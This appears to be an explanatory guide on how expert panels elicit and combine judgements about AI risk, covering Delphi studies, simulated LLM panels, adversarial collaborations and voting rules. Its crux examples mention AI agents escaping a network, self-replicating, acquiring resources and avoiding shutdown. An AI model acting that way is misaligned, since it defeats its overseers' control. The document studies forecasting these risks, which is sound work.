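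The study found consensus mostly at the extremes. Among ratings of how exposed different groups are to each risk, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the threshold, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The first part of the rule doesn't seem to explain this gap, since it allows answers of 2, 3 or 4 when the median is 3 but only 4 or 5 when the median is 5. A median in the middle of the scale may therefore reflect a real split, and a client shouldn't read it as agreement that the problem is moderate.

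On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, within five years. The researchers deliberately applied no consensus threshold, so these averages don't mean that the experts agreed. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects how precisely the study measured the average, and the experts' individual estimates varied much more. If 100 to 120 people answered, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the average. Because nobody can answer less than zero, most of the experts probably gave a figure below the average and a minority gave much higher ones.

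Participants also rated only the risks on which they considered themselves experts, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

Saeri and colleagues usefully distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a question of fact, so better data could settle it. Whether a company that rents out computing power is responsible for its customers' AI depends largely on values, and another round of questionnaires won't resolve it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve some of the disputes that their Delphi only exposed.

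The last round closed before the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, and the study came out about seven months later. It now gives ministers a careful record of opinion in late 2025. A standing panel could repeat a few of the questions every six months, with the same wording, to see which events change its members' minds.

### Panels of simulated experts

Recruiting experts and waiting for their replies takes months, so some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), each simulated panellist receives the question, the evidence and a persona, and gives an estimate. A mediator model then summarises the main statistics, the arguments for higher and lower estimates, and the points of agreement and disagreement. The panellists revise their estimates, and the organisers combine those from the last round.

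A panel of language models can copy the Delphi procedure faithfully, but the panellists may all be the same model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts with 40 roles, such as economist and futurist, all played by one small OpenAI model. The variety is meant to make the forecasts more accurate and robust. However, every role draws on the same training data, so the experts' errors are likely to be similar. By the formula for correlated judges, the 50 may be worth no more than one or two independent experts.

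A simulated panel doesn't tire or drop out, which *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) counts as an advantage. The study also ran for a fixed number of rounds, which prevents researchers from stopping when the results suit them. But it based later questions on the average answers rather than the most controversial ones, so it passed over the disagreements that a human panel would most need to discuss. Experiments on AI debates have found that models tend to agree with each other too early, which would make this worse.

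*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* compares a system that combines human and AI input with published expert panels on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. Even a close match would be weak evidence that a simulated panel on AI risk would be reliable, because the models may have read the published recommendations during training and the experts may be wrong. A better test would give a simulated panel and a human one the same questions about events in the next six months, then compare their Brier scores. Good scores would still be little evidence that the simulated panel can forecast events as rare as a catastrophe.

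A secretariat can already use simulated panels to prepare, for example by giving a model the draft question twenty times and checking whether the answers treat a borderline case differently. It should not add simulated estimates to real ones. If 50 simulated experts all answered 10%, the mean for all 59 would be about 12%, and the two members who fear a serious incident most would hardly affect the result.

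## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

A Delphi can show that one expert puts a risk at 2% and another at 70%, but it doesn't make them find out why they differ. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposing sides of a dispute first agree on which questions or tests would bear on it, then work on them together. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

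Adversarial collaboration suits science because opponents there can often design an experiment that would prove one of them wrong. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define it as a process in which opposing scientists "jointly design decisive tests". Bowes (2025) reports a collaboration that tested three hypotheses about political ideology and rigid beliefs in two studies with 6,181 participants. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so opponents on AI risk have to look for earlier events that both would accept as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such events.

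### The procedure

A panel could run an adversarial collaboration alongside its ordinary meetings:

1. The chair uses the first ballots to pick two or three pairs of members whose estimates are far apart, and gives each pair a moderator with no stake in the result.
2. Each member reads what the other considers the best case for their view.
3. Each member states the other's view until the other accepts the statement as fair.
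4. The pair lists possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change at least one member's mind on the main issue.
5. The secretariat turns the most promising cruxes into questions with a deadline, a threshold and a named judge.
6. Each member estimates the chance of a yes, and what their main estimate would be after a yes and after a no.
7. The secretariat publishes the cruxes, the estimates from before and after the exercise, and each member's reason for any change.

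The third step can also show that the two members read the main question differently, which they should settle before they look for cruxes.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute first tried a competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years, and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's staff took them through four stages of deliberation and offered rewards for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other participants' predictions.

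| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI specialists only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI specialists only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) called it puzzling that forecasters with an incentive to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging millions of words.

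Practical problems may be part of the explanation. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and one found it hard to connect with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may also have been unusual. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and parts of that movement have long worried about AI.

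Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where a poor score was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. But this evidence concerns only one side, and the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either.

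The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that, in a survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in a million") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for specialists and superforecasters, who were more used to the subject or to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

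### Eight weeks with the other side

Critics of the tournament said that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other, or that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk made well. The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants worked together from 1 April to 31 May 2023.

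The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants and helped choose the sceptics' background reading. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

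The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which the two people summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also questioned AI experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

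| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

Even the five-point fall on the concerned side had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

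Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these largely matched the other side's own lists. Both sides wrote, for example, that killing every human is hard and that the case for danger rests mostly on theory. But the organisers didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. A panel that follows the third step of the procedure strictly would have a better test of understanding.

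### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour. They then scored each question on how much its answer would change people's minds.

In an invented example from the nine-member panel, member 5 puts the chance of a serious incident by the end of 2029 at 10%, and member 8 puts it at 60%. They agree on a crux: "By the end of 2027, will an independent evaluator report that an AI agent broke out of a realistic copy of a company's network?"

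| | Member 5 | Member 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 50% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Estimate after a no | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

The secretariat should first check that each member's figures are consistent. The average of Member 5's two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each, must equal today's figure, and it does: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the estimate after a yes, calculated the other from this rule, and dropped 13 answers that made no sense.

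If the answer is yes, both members would be 20 points more worried and still 50 points apart. If it is no, the gap would shrink to 35 points. The members disagree about the probability of a yes, so the secretariat has to combine their estimates to find the expected gap. The study combined such estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Member 5's odds are 1 to 4 (0.25) and member 8's are even (1), so the combined odds are √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, which is a probability of one third. The expected gap is ⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × 35 = 40 points, so resolving the crux should reduce the disagreement by a fifth.

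A second score, the value of information, measures how much the answer would teach one person. It uses a formula for the distance between a new estimate p and an old estimate q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the chance of a yes times how far the person would move after a yes, plus the chance of a no times how far they would move after a no. The organisers divided this by the highest possible score, which belongs to a question that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Member 5's crux scores about 14% of that maximum and member 8's about 13%. In the real study, half of the concerned participants had no crux that scored above 5.3%, and half of the sceptics had none above 9.5%. The formula uses ratios, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would under simple subtraction.

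### What the cruxes revealed

The two sides would come closest together if they learned whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and would hardly change that estimate whatever the answer. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would move to 30.5% if the answer were yes and 19.4% if it were no. The gap between them would grow from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3 after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no. The study puts the expected reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. Calculating the expected gap directly gives a reduction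 of about 1.0 point. The two figures apparently differ because the study took its percentage from the logarithmic score and applied it to the gap. By either calculation, one of the best cruxes that 22 people found in two months would leave about 95% of the disagreement unresolved.

Most of the convergence on this question would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if the evaluators found nothing. If the evaluators did find something, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics thought that so unlikely that it barely affected the score.

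Some questions would push the sides further apart. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue its developers' goals, halved their own estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. A change of mind among superforecasters would influence the sceptics most. This is a reason for panels to avoid cruxes that an expert from one camp would have to judge.

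Two other popular topics, faster American economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI before deployment, had no value of information for the median participant on either side. Another question was whether AI would by 2030 be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. If it happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, still about 20 points apart. Participants also disagreed about how explosive growth, defined as world output more than 15% above its previous peak by 2070, would affect the risk. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four saw no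 effect.

The two sides were much closer on how capable AI would become. The median sceptic put the chance of AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The gap also narrowed when the organisers asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or a collapse in well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The two sides mainly disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

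The groups' different dates reflected a dispute about evidence. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted. Concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for humans to survive alongside far more capable AI. The sceptics trusted historical rates of change, while the concerned group thought AI would make those rates a poor guide. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

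*Conditional Trees*, the institute's companion study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used interviews instead of debate. It gathered 75 questions from 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and scored each question by its value of information. A panel without time for a full collaboration could use similar short interviews to collect candidate cruxes.

### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical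 Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This should make a convener somewhat more doubtful of the claim that dangerous AI is centuries away. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would want to harm anyone or be able to, and skill at forecasting test scores may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes.

The institute now follows opinion mainly through LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's aim as mapping the full range of views on AI and the reasons for them. The fourth wave, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about AI that speeds up the development of better AI, one of the mechanisms that worry some experts most. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the summer 2025 first wave about AI's overall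 effect on society by 2040. The surveys can't replace an adversarial collaboration, though, because they don't pair opponents.

A summary of forecasts can itself cause a dispute. In February 2026 the institute published results on when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It said that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's post. A convener can avoid such disputes by letting both sides check the summary before publication.

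No single number describes what experts think about AI risk, because the published figures come from different questions put to differently chosen people. Median estimates of the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100 range from 0.12% among the 2023 sceptics to 20% among the concerned, but the organisers chose both groups for their disagreement. The 21.5% average in the 2025 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covers a much wider class of catastrophe over only five years.

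New events had not settled the dispute by late 2026. For example, the UN panel and its critics disagreed on whether the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of training or of corporate oversight. *Roots* had warned of this difficulty. When a question mentions an AI resisting shutdown, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine an alarming case, while a sceptic imagines one that meets the definition only technically. The breach doesn't by itself answer the METR question, which requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. A panel that wants to learn from the next incident should therefore have both sides write down beforehand which details would count as a bad sign.

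### Whether it is worth the time

If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the *Roots* study, not counting the moderators' and analysts' work. The study produced a detailed account of where the two sides disagree, but very little agreement. A panel with a few months to report could run one or two pairs, with perhaps ten hours of work each, and should expect a list of cruxes rather than a shared estimate.

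Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. On a question about two AI-caused disasters of growing size, the concerned group's median estimate if the answer was yes was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour. Participants also seem to have misjudged what would change their minds. Many concerned participants said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several then lowered them because politicians had started taking notice. A member's statement of what would change their mind is still a useful guide to research, but the panel shouldn't treat it as a promise.

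The organisers concede much of this. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and that many of their cruxes are not reliably better than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, they ask whether fewer participants, more time and in-person meetings would work better. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

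They also defend the small size of the effects, arguing that the sceptics' initial estimates were too low to allow large expected changes. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. This is a fair point, and it means a low score doesn't show that a sceptic is closed-minded.

Their other defence is weaker because their own invented example contradicts it. They argue that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. In the example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both agree that explosive growth by 2030 would make extinction very likely, and they differ only on whether the growth will happen. Learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. Such questions can exist, and the study's failure to find one suggests that its participants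 disagreed about what events would mean as well as which would happen.

Another problem with long-run estimates is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. Most of the study's questions resolve by 2030, but the organisers leave open how much accuracy on those should increase trust in the longer forecasts.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right thing to argue about. In its example, a person knows that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. The evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star but leaves open a chance of up to 4/6. CSET calls these figures "Belief" and "Plausibility", and argues that AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness. A sceptic and a concerned panel member could each report both figures. If they agreed on what the evidence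 shows and differed only on what it leaves possible, the panel would know that more testing might help them both.

The pair may not always need to agree on the probability. Several sceptics in the *Roots* study considered their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The same participants would revise their estimates in response to METR's findings, as would many on the other side. A chair whose members disagree, with one at 1% and another at 25%, could therefore ask each what they would recommend at their own estimate, and may find that both would fund the same tests.

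## Ending the process: agreed text, vote or range of estimates

After two members have worked through the cruxes of their disagreement, one may still put a risk at 1% and the other at 25%, and the client still has to make a decision. The panel can finish by agreeing on a text, voting, or publishing its members' estimates with a summary figure. The choice of method can change the advice even when nobody's opinion changes, so the convener should make it before the panel meets.

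### The case for an agreed text

Agreement among experts can be strong evidence. Suppose nine experts judge a yes-or-no question independently, each is right 60% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all nine say yes, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁹, or about 38 to 1. Shared sources weaken the evidence. If they make the nine experts equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the odds fall to about 4 to 1.

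Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, cites the philosopher Miller's three conditions for treating a consensus as a mark of knowledge: the experts apply the same standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, argues that scientists' agreement is informative only if they were trying to be right. If they adjusted their claims to present a united front, readers have a reason to doubt those claims. A chair who tells members that they must agree therefore weakens the evidence their agreement would provide.

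Working towards agreed wording can also remove errors. Members who must all accept a text have to read each sentence and defend it to someone who would have written it differently. Members who only vote on a question don't have this reason to correct the text. The physical science volume of the 2007 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, had 152 lead authors and received more than 30,000 written comments from reviewers, according to UCAR, an American atmospheric research organisation.

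Finally, officials and companies find divided advice easier to ignore. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) argues for publishing dissent but cites evidence that even modest disagreement among scientists lowers public support for environmental policy. *The limits of consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticises the IPCC's reliance on agreement but acknowledges that the panel's agreed conclusion in 1990 about the speed of warming helped to start negotiations on the UN climate convention.

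Openness may reduce trust less than this suggests. *Policymaking During Crises* (Moore and MacKenzie, 2020) cites a study in which people who saw precise figures for uncertainty became more aware of it without trusting the source appreciably less. The two findings concern different situations, since a single source giving a range is less alarming than experts contradicting each other in public. A panel might therefore lose less trust if it publishes its disagreement as a range than if a dissenter reveals it to a newspaper.

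### The geneticists of 1956

In the mid-1950s, when the public was worried about fallout from nuclear tests, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of 16, mostly geneticists, how much radiation people could safely receive. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) studied how the panel weighed the benefits of consensus against reporting accurately how far its members disagreed. He found that concerns about credibility and authority shaped the outcome.

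Calabrese writes in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* that the geneticists each estimated how many children in the next one to ten generations would suffer from mutations caused by radiation. They hoped for similar figures, but their estimates differed wildly. According to Calabrese, the members thought publishing the estimates would undercut their main recommendation, to treat harm as proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. The panel wrote in its report that "all geneticists come out with the same basic conclusions".

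The sentence was fair but incomplete. The members agreed that any dose does some harm and that doubling the dose doubles the harm. But they disagreed widely about how much harm a given dose does, which a government also has to know to choose a limit.

Calabrese calls the omissions falsification, a much stronger claim than Beatty's. He supports the theory that low doses can be beneficial. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose response, though he says they did not fund this paper. A researcher who has debated him on the subject examined the literature of the time and concluded that the panel suppressed no calculations and that the evidence strongly favoured its view of how dose relates to harm.

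The report also disclosed some of the disagreement. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, James Crow, a member, later recalled that the main dispute was over whether to measure harm by its effect on evolutionary fitness. Many thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness, while Hermann Muller could think of no other way to count damage in the far future. The report describes two approaches and says that some geneticists prefer one and some the other. It also puts the dose that would double the natural mutation rate between 5 and 150 roentgens. A client could learn from the report that the science was uncertain, but not which members disagreed or why their totals differed.

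Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, report letters in which four members indicate that a third party wrote the public version. If so, someone who had not taken part in the argument chose the final wording.

Panels can have understandable reasons for masking disagreement, and Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two that Beatty discusses. One is the paternalistic view that the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents settle differences in private. The other is self-protection, because experts who contradict each other in public may seem not to know enough. Beatty adds that experts with a good record can point to it and disagree openly, while those without one may need to look united. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so an AI panel is strongly tempted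 to hide disagreement on the question where its client most needs to see it.

### The NIH's consensus conferences

From 1977 to 2013, a programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced more than 160 consensus reports on disputed medical questions, such as how to prevent Alzheimer's disease and how to treat hepatitis B. At a typical conference, a panel with no stake in the dispute listened to specialists for a day and a half, drafted its statement largely overnight and presented it the next morning.

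The organisers followed the US Supreme Court in allowing minority reports. Dang notes that panels produced only three over the life of the programme, fewer than one for every fifty reports. Neutral panellists may have had little to disagree about. But a dissenter would also have had to write a counter-statement that same night while colleagues waited, so the right to dissent may have been of little practical use.

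The philosopher Miriam Solomon has been the programme's most persistent critic. She objects that the conferences were meant to settle open questions but usually took place after most specialists had already agreed. She also objects that a short meeting with a deadline encourages the usual biases of group judgement. In *Consensus in Science* (Solomon, 2001), she argues more generally that science has often progressed without consensus, and that consensus therefore has no special standing as a sign of truth.

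*Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* reviews a debate in which Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defended medical consensus conferences. They distinguish agreement among researchers from agreement at the "interface" between researchers and the people who use their results. The second kind requires some of the first, so a conference can meet late and still serve its purpose, which is to tell doctors what the research supports.

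This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, but a panel that passes on a settled view adds no evidence that the view is right.

### Problems to solve and events to predict

Whether a panel should stop once it agrees depends on the task. Landemore's *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* treats discussion as a tool for solving problems and majority rule as a tool for prediction. Landemore and Scott Page later extended the argument to consensus.

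In problem solving, members can recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it. On the panel reviewing the company's monitoring software, for example, anyone could check the critics' arithmetic and the proposal to require 59 varied attempts. Members improve on each other's proposals until nobody can do better. If the panel agrees at that point, it has probably found the best answer it could, and a member who still objects has either made a mistake or noticed something worth hearing.

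A prediction offers no such moment of recognition. Nobody can look at "10% by the end of 2029" and see that it is correct. Members reach their figures from different models of the world, and a group gains from having several models because their errors partly cancel. An identity makes this exact:

(error of the average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their estimates

Suppose no serious incident happens by the end of 2029, so the right figure is 0. The example panel's nine estimates have an average squared error of 0.104 and a variance of 0.056. The difference, 0.048, is the squared error of their mean, 22%. If the members had instead argued until all nine said 22%, the variance would be zero and each member's squared error would be 0.048. The group's estimate would be no more accurate, and the group would have lost the information that its members had different reasons.

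Argument would help the group if it moved the mean estimate towards the truth, and hurt it if everyone adopted the model of a persuasive member who was wrong. Landemore and Page therefore recommend that deliberation on a prediction often end in "positive dissensus", in which members exchange facts, understand each other's models and correct what they can, then combine their estimates without resolving the remaining disagreement.

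The identity doesn't show that more disagreement is always better, because adding a member with an absurd estimate increases the average error as well as the variance. Many questions also mix the two tasks. Hulme refers to a 2018 experiment in which 29 teams of similarly qualified analysts used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The result depended on choices of method that reasonable analysts could defend, even though the question looked like a problem with a checkable answer.

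### The IPCC and the upper end of the range

At the IPCC, teams of scientists first agree on the chapters of a report, and then government delegates and scientists agree on the summary for policymakers line by line. Officials from 113 governments approved the summary for the 2007 volume on physical science. Delegates can ask for changes, but the scientists can refuse any that contradict the chapters. The procedure's greatest strength is probably that it makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later. However, an objector can easily succeed by asking for a vaguer sentence. The rules allow formal minority reports, but Hulme notes that members rarely use them.

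In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, and three colleagues argued that this reliance on agreement had begun to hide the worst possibilities. They wrote that the IPCC's focus on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds. They thought that governments had accepted that the problem was real and now needed to know about the more extreme outcomes that "consensus may exclude or downplay".

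Their main example was the 2007 report's projection that the sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not yet understand it well enough to model. Dang says the authors could not agree on how much melting ice would add, so they omitted it to reach a consensus. An engineer who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have built a sea wall too low for the outcome that worried glaciologists most.

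According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in *Science* in January 2008 called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's summary had said that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres and that larger rises could not be excluded. So the IPCC had disclosed the possibility, but only in the text and not in the numbers that engineers copy.

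Agreed ranges can also become anchors. Hulme cites a 1998 analysis of the IPCC's estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, a range that set the terms of the policy debate. Readers may wrongly assume that such a range covers every serious opinion, rather than only what its authors could agree to publish.

The IPCC later found better wording. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The authors could print the higher figure without agreeing on how probable it was, because they only had to agree that it could not be excluded. The UN's AI panel, which claims a "broad consensus" on its text, could treat loss of control in the same way and report the highest estimate its members consider defensible.

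### Majority and unanimity

A panel that votes can reach a decision without agreeing on wording, and the count shows how many members support it. The usual argument for majority rule is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If members judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Nine members who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single member and is right 27% of the time.

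A unanimity rule favours whatever outcome applies when members fail to agree. Suppose all nine members of a panel must agree before it issues a warning, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If they judge independently and vote accordingly, the panel will warn of a real danger only about 1% of the time. If the company instead needs all nine votes to release a model, one doubter can block the release. A convener who requires consensus should therefore also specify in the rules what happens if the panel doesn't reach it.

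The voting rule may also change how members vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, pointed out that under unanimity a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty. Take three jurors whose private readings of the evidence are each right 80% of the time, and suppose one juror's reading points to innocence. If the other two vote guilty on their own readings, the odds of guilt are still 4 to 1, or 80%, as in the earlier example of herding on a drug panel. A juror who would convict at 75% certainty should therefore vote guilty, against their own reading. Unlike in the herding example, this juror doesn't need to see the other votes, only to know the rule. If several jurors reason this way, unanimity may lead to more convictions of innocent people, even though it is meant to protect them.

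Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. As predicted, many participants voted to convict under unanimity even though their private information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011) later found in an experiment that the voting rules produced much more similar results when members could talk to each other before voting.

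For a safety panel, the individual behaviour is the more worrying result. A member with doubts about a release may vote yes, thinking that eight colleagues can't all have missed the problem. If members are reluctant to use a veto, it protects the public less than it appears to. The secretariat can check for this by comparing the final votes with the first ballots.

Requiring unanimity can also improve discussion. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington compared mock juries that had to be unanimous with others that needed ten or eight votes out of twelve. Juries that could decide by majority tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, and members of small factions spoke less. Unanimous juries took longer and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. A panel could get some of this benefit without giving each member a veto by fixing the length of the discussion in advance,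 whatever the likely result.

Moore and MacKenzie report that US expert committees have voted on whether substances cause cancer, and that the votes showed members from different disciplines judging risk differently. An agreed text would have hidden those differences. If the computer scientists on an AI panel vote one way and the lawyers another, the client should ask whether the two groups are answering the same question.

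### When outsiders can see the votes

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes how each of its nine members voted on interest rates. The European Central Bank does not publish individual votes, partly to protect the governors of national central banks from pressure at home. Members of an AI safety panel who depend on their governments for research money may face similar pressure if their votes are published.

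Published votes don't always show what members think. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, studied transcripts of the committee that sets US interest rates. Between 1989 and 1997, members disagreed over the interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion, but only about 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Most of those who disagreed voted with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, so the public record left out roughly three-quarters of the disagreement.

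In 1993 the same committee agreed to release full transcripts of its meetings after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used text analysis to compare newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. It found that the newer members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. Its measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

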